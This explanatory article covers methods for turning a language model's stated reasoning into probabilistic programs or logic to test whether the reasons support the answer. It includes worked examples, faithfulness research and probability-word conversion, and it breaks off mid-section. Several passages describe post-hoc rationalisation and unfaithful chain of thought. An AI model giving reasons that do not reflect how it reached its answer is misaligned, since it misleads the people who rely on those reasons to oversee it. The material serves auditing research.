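# Turning a language model's stated reasoning into an executable probabilistic model to check it

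## What is being checked, and the probability theory it needs

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons for their answers in ordinary prose, and most readers judge these reasons by whether they sound right. When the reasons contain probabilities, or claims that could be turned into probabilities, they can be checked more strictly. A person or a second language model rewrites the reasons as a probabilistic model, a computer calculates the answer that follows from it, and that answer is compared with the one the language model gave.

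### The bridge example

In an invented example, someone asks a language model how likely a city's new bridge is to open on time. The model writes that one in ten such bridge projects finishes on time. It adds that this contractor's record is three times as common among on-time projects as among late ones, and that an early permit, which this project has, is twice as common. From these figures, it concludes that the chance is 60%.

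Everything before the 60% is the *rationale*, the natural-language reasons a language model gives for an answer, before or after giving it. This rationale is also a *chain of thought*, because the model wrote it out step by step before answering. The full text of a chain of thought is a *reasoning trace*. The 60% is the *stated answer*. We still need to find the *implied answer*, which is the result of running an explicit model built from the rationale, either on a computer or, as here, by hand.

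The calculation starts with the *prior*, the probability before anyone looks at the particulars of this project, which here is one in ten. The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. One in ten becomes 1:9. The probability equals the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse at 7-to-5 to win, which has a 7/12 chance.

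Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rationale doesn't include a comparison group for "three times as common". The natural reading is "as among late projects", which gives the contractor's record a likelihood ratio of 3 and the early permit a ratio of 2.

Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the ordinary form of the rule is P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), where the bar means "given". Write the same line for "not H", divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels:

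P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. For the bridge, 1:9 times 3 is 3:9, and 3:9 times 2 is 6:9. Odds of 6:9 are a probability of 6/(6 + 9), or 40%, but the stated answer was 60%.

The rule is easy to test on real counts. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died in 2000, and about 1.36 million of the dead were among the 16.6 million people aged 75 or over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who died that year were 10.12 times as likely to be that old as people who survived it. Multiplying the prior odds of death, roughly 0.0088, by 10.12 and converting the result to a probability gives an 8.2% chance of death for someone in that age group. Dividing 1.36 million by 16.6 million gives the same figure.

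Multiplying by the second ratio required assuming *conditional independence*. Among on-time projects, knowing the contractor's record must not change the probability of an early permit, and the same must hold among late ones. This assumption may be false. If contractors with good records are the ones who file early, the permit may add nothing once the record is known. Its ratio is then 1, the odds stay at 3:9, and the answer is 25%. Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger than the product of the separate ratios. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) works through a DNA case in which several genetic markers bear on whether a sample is of Samoan origin. Multiplying the markers' separate likelihood ratios gives 163, while the exact calculation, which allows for the markers' shared dependence on subpopulation, gives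 302. Nothing in the bridge rationale indicates whether its two clues are conditionally independent, and 40% follows if they are treated that way.

It is sometimes easier to add the logarithms of the odds and likelihood ratios than to multiply the ratios themselves. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper on an early medical expert system that was put online in 2013, long after it was written, traces the idea to Charles Peirce in 1878 and calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". In natural logarithms, the odds for the bridge start at −2.20, the record adds 1.10 and the permit adds 0.69. The total is about −0.41, which is again a probability of 40%.

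The stated and implied answers therefore differ by 20 points. This difference counts as a *mismatch* only if it is larger than the variation expected from repeated translation and sampling, since the same model might write 50% on a second try and a second translator might read the text differently. A mismatch can come from bad arithmetic, a reason the model left out, or a faulty translation, among other things, and one calculation doesn't give enough evidence to tell these apart.

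### Faithful, valid, plausible and correct

The calculation tests whether the reasons support the answer. It does not show what happened inside the language model, and researchers use separate terms for these two questions.

The best-known distinction is between plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. They describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, generates a text to go with each prediction. This training makes the text convincing, but nothing in it ties the text to the prediction. They then imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the program reached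 it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it can have legal consequences.

A rationale is *valid* if its steps support its conclusion, whether or not they produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also requires each step to be correct under the rules of its domain, so a false premise makes a trace invalid. The looser definition is more useful for checking a rationale against its own conclusion, and the truth of the premises can be checked separately. *Correct* means true to the world. A single outcome can't show whether a probability is correct, because a 60% chance that a bridge opens on time is compatible with it opening on time or late. The sensible standard is how often projects with the same features finish on time.

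Any two of these properties can come apart, and the bridge supplies most of the cases.

- **Plausible but not valid.** The original rationale reads well and has a number in every clause, yet its steps give 40%.
- **Valid but not plausible.** A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone tests positive. In the lecture slides where Holtzen (2024) works through this example, the chance of disease is about 17%. The steps are sound and many people will not believe them.
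- **Valid but not correct.** Suppose the model had concluded 40%, but in this city one project in three finishes on time. The steps still support 40%, and the right figure is 75%.
- **Correct but not valid.** Suppose 60% of projects with this record and an early permit do finish on time. Then the stated answer was right all along, with reasons that do not lead to it.
- **Valid but not faithful.** The model has picked up the figure 40% from a newspaper story in its training data, answers 40%, and composes the base rate and the two ratios to fit. This is *post-hoc rationalisation*, reasons written to suit an answer reached in some other way.
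- **Faithful but neither plausible nor valid.** The model writes "the question mentioned 60%, so 60%", and that is what happened.

Faithfulness is also different from correctness. A model may rely on exactly the base rate it reports, even if that rate is wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct even though the model reached the same conclusion through different reasoning. Checking only whether the explanation is good would not reveal that it is unfaithful.

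Of the four, validity is the easiest to test directly by running a rationale. Faithfulness is much harder to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may measure different things. Nwadike and colleagues recommend changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Experiments of this kind have found answers that barely change after large edits to the reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. This suits the bridge example well enough, since the base rate might have determined the answer while the permit had no effect.

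### From sentences to a network and a program

With only three numbers, the odds can be worked out by hand. In a longer rationale, some reasons depend on others, and someone has to write down which ones. A *Bayesian network* is a standard way to do this. *Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2010) describes its two parts. The first is a graph with one node for each variable and arrows that never form a loop. The second is a set of tables, one for each node, listing the node's probabilities given the values of the nodes that point to it.

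The network for the bridge example has three nodes, On time, Record and Permit, with one arrow from On time to Record and another from On time to Permit. The missing arrow between Record and Permit represents the independence assumption made earlier. In general, each variable in a network is independent of everything that is not downstream of it, once the values of its direct parents are known. This rule and the probability tables together determine exactly one probability distribution. In the bridge example, five numbers determine the probabilities of all eight combinations of yes and no, with one number for On time and two each for Record and Permit. Adding an arrow from Record to Permit would raise the count to seven.

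The arrows in this network show only how the probabilities factor, not what causes what. For example, a bridge opening next year did not cause its contractor's past record. People often do read the arrows as causes, and Darwiche notes that this is how they usually build such networks by hand. A network with this shape, where one hidden answer points to several clues, is called naive Bayes.

A *probabilistic program* can describe the same distribution and many others. It contains random choices and observed facts, which together define a probability distribution over its outputs. Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, describes the notation as much like ordinary code with calls to a random number generator, plus one extra construct, "observe". *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a minimal example, a program that tosses two fair coins, observes that at least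 one came up heads, and returns both results. The observation rules out two tails, so each of the three remaining outcomes has probability 1/3.

Here is the bridge, where `flip(p)` comes out true with probability p:

```
on_time = flip(0.10)
record  = flip(0.60 if on_time else 0.20)
permit  = flip(0.80 if on_time else 0.40)
observe(record)
observe(permit)
return on_time
```

The first three lines make random choices, the next two state what is known about this project, and the last is the *query*, the quantity someone wants to know. The simplest way to run the program is what Jacobs calls rejection sampling, which runs it from the top, discards the run if an observation is false, and starts again. In a thousand runs, about 100 projects will be on time, of which about 48 will have both the record and the permit. About 900 will be late, of which about 72 will have both. That leaves about 120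 runs, with about 48 on time, or 40%.

The rationale gives only ratios, but the program needs two probabilities for each clue, just as the disease example needed both the 99% and the 5%. The *translator*, the person or language model that turns the text into the explicit model, therefore had to make up 0.60 and 0.20. This choice doesn't affect the current query, because any pair in the ratio three to one gives 40%, but it can affect others. If the permit had *not* come early, the answer would be 10% with 0.80 and 0.40 in the third line, and 23% with 0.20 and 0.10, which fit the rationale equally well. The program will print a number for that query even though the rationale doesn't determine one.

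The bridge doesn't strictly need a program, but a program helps when a rationale contains branches, repeated steps, or an observation that applies only in some cases. The translator can then use ordinary programming features, such as conditionals and loops, instead of drawing every case as a node.

### What the explicit model is a model of

The same notation can describe three different things, and readers can easily lose track of which one a given piece of code describes.

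A *problem program* describes the situation the question is about. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) wrote one for a tug-of-war tournament, in which each player has a random strength, centred on 50, and a random degree of laziness. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, then translated English sentences into Church, a probabilistic programming language. A report that Josh had beaten Lio became an observation, and a question about who would win became a query. From Josh's victories so far, the program calculated a 23.9% chance that a newcomer named Gabe would beat him. The program describes players and matches and does not include a language model's reasons for an answer.

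A *rationale program* describes only what is in the rationale, whether or not it is correct. Richardson, Feng and colleagues, in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, turn each step of a chain of thought into a random yes-or-no variable. One of their examples asks whether the members of The Police could perform lawful arrests, and the first step of the trace is that they were musicians. The number attached to that step, 0.86, is the probability the language model assigned to producing the sentence at that point, not the probability that the band members were musicians. The bridge program is also a rationale program, but its main numbers are the rationale's claims about bridges.

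A *behavioural model* is a statistical model of the language model itself, fitted to its answers over many inputs. For the bridge, a researcher could give the language model several hundred invented projects, varying the base rate, the record and the permit independently, and estimate how much each one changes the stated answer. If the language model treats an early permit as its rationale claims, the permit should raise the log-odds of its answers by about 0.69. An estimate near zero would mean that the permit has little effect on the answers, even though the rationale mentions it. Studies that compare behaviour with an ideal look similar but have a different aim. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models with near-optimal policies on a task that involved gathering evidence and then deciding. It found that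 extended reasoning greatly improved how well the models used the evidence. The study measures behaviour against the right way to do the task, so it belongs with the problem programs even though its data are behavioural.

Which comparison to make depends on the question:

| Compare | With | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | Implied answer from the rationale program | Do the reasons support the answer? |
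| Stated answer | Answer from a problem program | Is the answer right, if the program describes the situation well? |
| Implied answer | Answer from a problem program | Would the reasons, properly followed, have led to a good answer? |
| Weights given in the rationale | Weights in a behavioural model | Do the reasons given have the influence on the answers that the text claims? |

Suppose the city's engineers build a problem program from their own files and it gives 35%. The model's stated 60% is then far too high, but the probability implied by its rationale would have been close. Someone who compared only the answers would conclude that the model has little knowledge of bridges, even though its reasons were nearly good enough.

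The first two rows are the easiest to confuse, because the program for a rationale about bridges and the program for the problem itself can be the same six lines of code. They differ in where their numbers come from. If a translator knows that one in five such projects finishes on time, they might put 0.20 in the first line because it is the better figure. The program would then return 60%, exactly the stated answer, and the gap would close even though the rationale still contains "one in ten".

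## Extracting premises, steps and dependencies from the text

The bridge rationale was easy to translate because it was a few sentences long and used each figure once. Most rationales are longer and less tidy. Before writing a program, the translator has to separate the text into claims, decide which the model assumed and which it inferred, and work out what each inferred claim depends on. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the answer. Suppose the bridge rationale had repeated, just before its conclusion, that early permits are twice as common among on-time projects. A translator who took this for a new clue would multiply the odds by 2 again, making them 12:9. The implied answer would then be 57%, close enough to the stated 60% to nearly hide the mismatch.

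### Argument frames and Bayesian networks

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts. The *claim* is what the argument tries to establish, and the *grounds* are the facts offered for it. The *warrant* justifies the step from grounds to claim, and the *backing* justifies the warrant. The *modal qualifier* gives the strength of the argument, and the *rebuttals* are circumstances in which it would fail. In the bridge example, the contractor's record is the grounds, opening on time is the claim, and "three times as common" is the qualifier. The rationale has no backing, since it doesn't explain where the three comes from. It also has no rebuttal, such as the contractor having lost its best crew last year.

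*A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (Laskey, 2013), written around 1990, uses Toulmin's parts in a design for software that builds Bayesian networks. The software would keep general knowledge in schemata, which are patterns of typical situations. It would use the schemata to construct arguments and assemble the network from those arguments. Each argument is a frame with six slots. The grounds and the claim supply the nodes, and the qualifier supplies the probability. The other three slots are not used in the calculation but allow the software to repair the network later. The warrant points to the knowledge behind the argument, the backing points to a causal model, and an observed rebuttal triggers a revision.

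People argue from effects to causes as readily as from causes to effects, but the arrows in a network can't form loops. Laskey therefore orders the nodes from cause to effect, whichever way the argument runs. In her example, a necklace is missing and its owner suspects the maid. The owner reasons from the missing necklace to the maid's dishonesty, but the arrow runs from the dishonesty to the missing necklace. Another possible cause, that children played in the room, also has an arrow to the missing necklace, and learning that they did play there lowers the suspicion of the maid. If both arrows were reversed, the network would need another arrow between the maid and the children to give the same result.

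With a causal ordering, the bridge network would also need a node for the contractor's competence, which influences both the past record and the opening date. Competence does not appear in the rationale, so the node would belong in a problem program, not a rationale program.

Laskey's design starts from stored knowledge. Extracting arguments from ordinary prose became a separate field, *argument mining*, which usually uses a simpler scheme in which premises support or attack claims. *Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs* (Lenz, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2020) describes a complete system for English and German. On English essays, it separated argumentative sentences from the rest with 80% accuracy, but its recall was 100%, and a classifier that marked every sentence as argumentative would score about the same. It distinguished claims from premises with 52%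 accuracy, close to chance, and support from attack with 68% accuracy on material from an online debating site. One version links each premise to the nearest claim. Unlike some argument graphs, the system's graphs record only structure and have no numbers from which to compute an answer.

### Labels for reasoning traces

Current language models parse arguments far better than those classifiers did, but a scheme of claims and premises still suits reasoning traces badly. Its designers had in mind essays and court judgments, which writers put in order before anyone reads them. A language model generates a trace from left to right and can't revise it, so the false starts stay in. In an example from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a model counts the hydrogen atoms in a reaction and gets 6, writes "Wait, no", and then counts 4. The trace contains both counts, though only the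 4 belongs in the argument.

The older schemes also tend to require a tree. Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes how the clauses of a text relate, doesn't allow links to cross. Fitting traces to such a tree would mean deleting about 43% of the links that Lee and colleagues found. ReasoningFlow uses a graph whose arrows always run from earlier to later text and may cross. A node is usually a sentence, or part of one when its parts serve different purposes. Each node except the user's text gets one of eight labels. The right-hand column below adds a reasonable way to treat each label when writing a rationale program.

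| Label | What it marks | Treatment in a rationale program |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Outside knowledge, such as a law or a constant | Premise |
| Assumption | Something supposed for the moment, true or not | Premise, but only for the steps that rely on it |
| Reasoning | New content derived from earlier nodes | Inferred claim |
| Conclusion | An intermediate or final answer | Query; the last one gives the stated answer |
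| Restatement | A repeat of earlier text | Merge with the original |
| Example | An instance of a general idea | Evidence only if a later step generalises from it |
| Planning | What the model will do next | Leave out |
| Reflection | An opinion about an earlier node | Leave out, or keep as a sign of confidence |

A reflection such as "I'm not sure about this" adds no information about the problem itself, but it is some evidence of how reliable the step before it is. In the maths and science traces of three reasoning models, steps that drew a positive reflection were correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for steps that drew an uncertain one and 46% for a negative one.

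Fourteen further labels describe the links. For example, an "infer" link runs from a premise to its result, a "verify" link from a step to a plan to check it, a "backtrack" link from one plan to its replacement, and an "attack" link from a claim to the later text that corrects it. *REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), which uses an earlier version of the scheme, includes a search program that finds verification by looking for a step, a plan to check it, and a later node that follows from the plan and supports or refutes the step. This helps when assigning probabilities, because a translator who can identify a check won't count a repeated calculation as a second piece of evidence.

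Two annotators independently applied these labels to 31 traces and agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.89 for nodes and 0.92 for links. Both annotators were among the paper's authors, and they worked from the same division into nodes, so the figures don't measure disagreement about how to divide a trace. Language models did well on nodes but less well on links, which a rationale program needs most. Their best F1 scores, which count both wrong and missed labels against the model, were 0.87 for nodes and 0.65 for links.

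Once the graph exists, a translator can follow the arrows back from the final answer and discard everything else, which removes much of a long trace. Of the steps that a language model judge flagged as wrong in the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% had no path to the final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a right one. A manual check of 153 flagged errors rejected about a fifth of them. Even so, a program built from every sentence of a trace would include many mistakes that the model had already abandoned.

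A link in the graph means that one step relies on another in the text, but the earlier step may not have influenced the model. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a measurement taken inside one model, the change in the probabilities of a later step's words when an earlier step is hidden from the model. These changes predicted the links little better than connecting each step to its nearest neighbours did. Extraction can therefore recover the stated reasoning, but other tests are needed to check whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

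### Extracting claims and the rules that connect them

ReasoningFlow labels a trace without translating its content. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) also extracts claims from the trace. It uses logic puzzles on a grid, where a computer can check a claim such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9". The system extracts claims twice, once with fixed text patterns that a language model then completes, and once with a language model alone. It merges the results, and a language model removes claims that the nearby text doesn't support.

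For each claim, the system then gives a language model the trace up to that point and the claims already found. The model either names one rule that derives the claim from earlier ones or returns nothing, in which case the system treats the claim as stated rather than derived. If the rule needs a premise that isn't in the trace, the system inserts a placeholder for it.

In the paper's manual check of 200 of these rule applications, 151 (75.5%) were completely correct. Most errors were missing premises, and invented links were less common. The standard was strict, but a rationale program needs all its links. If errors were independent, a five-step chain would be entirely correct only about a quarter of the time. Repeated extraction from the same trace also gave somewhat different claims. The average overlap between runs (the claims two runs shared as a fraction of all claims in either) ranged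 from 0.79 to 0.98, depending on which model had written the trace. A mismatch has to be larger than this variation to be meaningful.

### VeriCoT: testing each step with a logic solver

Puzzles come with their rules written out, but in medicine or law, many of the premises a step depends on are somewhere in a document or are common knowledge that nobody writes down. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for these premises. The system translates each step into *first-order logic*, a formal language with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and passes the result to a solver called Z3.

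A step follows from what the system has already accepted if the solver finds that the step can't be false while all of that is true. If the step can't be true alongside what the system has accepted, it is a contradiction. Often neither is the case, so a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. The system translates these into logic too, discards any that conflict with what it has accepted, and repeats the test with the rest added. A step that still doesn't follow is labeled "ungrounded", and one that the system can't translate into logic is labeled "untranslatable".

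The paper's example asks whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The trace has four steps.

1. *Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.* Nothing has been accepted yet, so the system takes the same statement from the question as a premise.
2. *Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.* This doesn't follow from a birth year alone. The language model supplies a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and now it does.
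3. *A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.* The source document has a broader rule that covers everyone under 21, and the step follows from it.
4. *Charlie qualifies.* This follows from the earlier steps with nothing added.

The example also shows that a solver uses only the premises it is given. According to the paper, the system would report a contradiction if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15". It wouldn't with the premises as written, because they set an upper limit of 18 on Charlie's age, and a ten-year-old satisfies both limits. To find a contradiction, the solver also needs the premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023, which human readers supply without noticing.

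Feng and colleagues tested the system on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column below follows from their other figures.

| Questions | Traces that pass | Pass without the premise search | Right answers among traces that pass | Right answers among traces that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of rules and facts) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 80% |
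| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, passing the check is a good sign that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions it makes little difference, because most of the failing traces also end in right answers. The most common failure there and elsewhere was an ungrounded step. When the model was given the errors and rewrote its reasoning, the pass rates rose to 60%, 33% and 25%, but the share of right answers rose or fell by less than two points. The model had mostly found better arguments for answers that were no more accurate. This improves validity, but post-hoc rationalisation would look roughly the same.

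A later system, *LogicTrack* (2026), runs the check while the model is still reasoning. It splits each proposed step into context, implicit assumptions and conclusion, and makes the conclusion available to later steps only if it passes. In both systems, the solver's guarantee applies only to the translation, so bad reasoning can still yield a valid proof if the language model mistranslates a step or supplies a false premise.

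### What logic leaves out

The solver checks only whether each step follows deductively, and no step in the bridge rationale does. "The contractor has a good record" doesn't entail "the bridge will open on time", because a contractor with a good record can still finish late. A system like VeriCoT would call the step ungrounded, or it might add a premise such as "contractors with good records finish on time". That premise would make the step valid, but it is false and stronger than what the rationale claimed.

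Adding information also causes trouble because it can raise or lower a probability, whereas in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In an example that Laskey uses, the probability that Tweety flies is 0.9 given that she is a bird, but it can drop to 0.05 given that she is a turkey. The 0.9 leaves 0.1 for all the exceptions that nobody thought worth listing.

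The logic can include the probabilities themselves, since solvers such as Z3 can do arithmetic. With Bayes' rule and conditional independence as premises, a solver could show that 60% contradicts the rest of the bridge rationale. But that result depends on the probability model, which somebody still has to choose. Logic remains useful for the parts of a rationale that are all or nothing, such as whether a project counts as a bridge under the city's rules.

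### Traces written in a fixed form

Much of the difficulty comes from free prose, and one response is to have the model write in a more regular format. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its traces as if they were the record of a Python program. Each step has a name from a short list, with its inputs and outputs marked. The code doesn't run, so the output of a step such as `evaluate_rule` is whatever the model writes. But the steps and their inputs are explicit, so nobody has to extract them.

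This format allows simple checks, called audits. The main test was medical scoring, where the model reads a patient's notes and adds up points under a list of rules. One audit checks that there is an evaluation step for every rule. It failed in 14% of traces, and the model got 21% of those cases right, against 47% when the audit passed. Another checks the final addition, which was wrong in 20% of traces. The model got 26% of those cases right, against 48% when the audit passed. So the audits find real faults, but traces that passed either one still had wrong answers more than half the time. The audits can detect a skipped rule, but most can't detect an error such as copying the wrong blood pressure from the notes.

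On tasks that use a formula instead of rules, an audit that required exact equality found inexact arithmetic in about half the traces. These errors were real, but they didn't affect accuracy because the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

These audits are written by hand for each task. A statistical version instead learns the usual order of step names and flags unusual traces. On the formula tasks, 97% of answers were correct in the most typical third of traces, compared with 72% in the least typical third. The statistical version did not work as well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was prompted to use the same format. On the rule-based tasks, Claude's more typical traces led to correct answers less often, though the difference could have been due to chance.

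The format didn't reduce accuracy, as the model scored 43% on the rule-based tasks, against 38% for one trained the same way to write ordinary prose. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses a stricter format, in which the model lists each step's premises, its conclusion in formal logic and the single rule applied. These lists come close to being a dependency graph. The drawback of any such format for checking rationales is that it changes the rationale being checked. A model trained to fill in a form may give different reasons from the ones it would have written freely, and the form doesn't make those reasons faithful.

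### Unstated premises

Almost every argument is an *enthymeme*, meaning that it leaves out at least one premise. VeriCoT does far worse without its premise search, which shows how much arguments leave out. The translator has to supply some of the missing premises, or hardly any rationale will run. But adding enough premises can make any argument valid.

Probabilities make it especially easy to add a premise that makes the answers match. One more clue with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would raise the bridge rationale's 40% to the stated 60%, and a translator could easily think of one, perhaps a penalty clause for late completion. Some likelihood ratio will turn any probability strictly between 0 and 1 into any other, so a translator who keeps looking for a missing premise until the answers match will never report a mismatch.

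Supplying a premise is interpretation when the text, read in the ordinary way, already commits its writer to it. Reading the bridge rationale's "three times as common" as a comparison with late projects is interpretation. The penalty clause is an invention, since nothing in the rationale suggests it. Charlie's case shows that the difference can depend on a single detail. In a shortened version of the example, the only context is that Charlie lives with Bob, yet the trace calls Bob his parent. Elsewhere in the paper, the question includes the detail "Charlie is Bob's son", which establishes the premise. Without that detail, the premise that decides the case would be an invention.

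Even trained people disagree about whether a statement follows from a text. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from a set of confidentiality agreements, asking whether a statement strictly follows from a clause. Under this standard, 71 labels changed from "entailed" to "neutral", and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral". For example, one clause allows a company to use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It follows that the company may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or merely lacked support.

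Language models tend to fill in missing assumptions. When asked directly, all five models in that study often marked neutral statements as entailed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 20% of all cases, compared with 4% when Z3 used the same model's translation. The solver more often made the opposite error, marking entailed statements as neutral because the translation lacked an assumption it needed.

A language model can also write premises on request. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), a model received a premise and a claim and wrote one to three intermediate steps connecting them. The researchers used the same method to have it write premises that contradicted the claim or left it unsupported. Plausible intermediate steps are therefore weak evidence that the original writer had those steps in mind, particularly if whoever supplied them already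 knew the claim they had to reach.

Translators can repair an argument without adding a visible premise. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems that translate mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on correct steps from mathematical reasoning and on versions altered to be wrong. A good translator should turn a wrong step into a false statement, but many of the outputs were provable, which the paper calls *silent correction*. In one case the system changed a variable from a real number to a whole number. No whole number could satisfy the step's assumptions, so the statement became provable, because anything follows from assumptions that can't be true. All four systems with special training for the task made silent corrections often, and the ones that handled correct steps best did so most. General-purpose models, including Claude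 Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did so much less. A related hazard is that a translator may solve the problem itself.

The safest practice is to keep the supplied premises separate. VeriCoT records whether each one came from the source or from common sense, and a second language model judges whether it is acceptable. That model accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises but judged only 77% to 81% of them necessary. Berdoz and colleagues are more cautious and use placeholders that mark a missing premise without supplying one. The translator can run a rationale program with and without each added premise. If the bridge answer is 40% without the penalty clause and 60% with it, the reader can see that the agreement depends on the clause.

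### When the text is not the trace

All of this requires the translator to have access to the model's reasoning. Berdoz and colleagues reported GPT-5's accuracy on their puzzles but extracted graphs only from open models, because companies with closed models usually don't release the reasoning traces. Closed models often return a summary of their reasoning instead.

A summary is still a rationale, so anyone can test whether it supports the answer. But the summarizer probably dropped the abandoned branches and repeated checks, which makes extraction easier, and may have dropped a premise too. If the full bridge trace mentioned a penalty clause and the summary left it out, the rationale program would return 40%, and the omission would cause the 20-point gap. A summary can also hide the fact that a step didn't follow. From the summary alone, a translator can't tell whether a gap was in the original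 reasoning or introduced by the summary, and a premise that looks invented may have been in the original.

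## Assigning probabilities to stated reasons

The bridge rationale included figures, but most rationales are vaguer. A more typical version would be "Such projects rarely finish on time, but this contractor's record is strong evidence that the bridge will. The early permit also helps a little, so the bridge will probably open on time." A translator can extract the same three nodes and two arrows from this version, but no numbers for the probability tables.

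The translator can get probabilities by looking up each word in a conversion table, asking the model for them, or using *token probabilities*, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. The program will run with any of these, but they measure different things.

| Source | What the number measures | For "it will probably open on time" |
|---|---|---|
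| Conversion table | How readers usually interpret a word | What people, or models, take "probably" to mean on any subject |
| Stated probability | What the model writes when someone asks how probable an event is | The chance it reports that this bridge opens on time |
| Token probability | How likely the model was to produce that text at that point | The chance of its writing "probably" there and not "perhaps" |

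### Converting words into numbers

Researchers have measured what people mean by probability words for over half a century. Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 such studies is a common benchmark. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) compared 19 language models with it. They asked each model to give a whole number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and repeated this ten times per expression. The prompts didn't mention any particular event.

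The models put the words in the same order as people do and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models' numbers were generally higher. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. Some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near fifty, so the average of 37 describes few of them. The upward shift may be about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues call this difference suggestive.

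If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, the probabilities assigned to them would add up to 100%. The models' probabilities add up to about 96%, and people's add up to 85%. Suppose a rationale says that a project is "unlikely to be late", and a translator uses the human figures to estimate the probability that it will be on time. Subtracting the figure for "unlikely" from 100% gives a result 15 percentage points higher than rewording the phrase as "likely to be on time" and using the figure for "likely".

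Petridis and colleagues also asked each model for a word to describe a number and then, in a separate query, for the number that the word describes. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time, so a conversion table built from their answers would be of little use.

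Which table to use depends on the purpose. The model's own readings are better evidence of what a word means in its rationale, and the human readings show how a reader will interpret it. The choice can change the result noticeably. If the bridge rationale had used only the word "possible" for such projects finishing on time, with the same likelihood ratios of 3 and 2, the implied answer would be 78% with the human average and 86% with the models' average. Context adds more uncertainty, since earlier work that Petridis and colleagues cite found that models give the same word a higher number when it accompanies a statement they judge to be true.

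None of this helps with "strong evidence", which describes a likelihood ratio rather than the probability of an event. The eleven expressions include no phrases for likelihood ratios. Petridis and colleagues leave comparative phrases to future work, noting that "more likely" could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%. The likelihood ratios for those rises are about 1.6 and 13.5. Applied to the bridge's base rate of 10%, the smaller ratio gives 15% and the larger gives 60%, which matches the stated answer.

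### Token probabilities and events

Token probabilities are precise and available without asking the model an extra question. But in *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that these numbers are not generally probabilities of events in the world. Their main example uses three requests about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

- **Complete the sentence "The coin landed on".** The token probabilities reflect how people write about coins. Models tend to favour "heads" even when the prompt says that the coin is fair.
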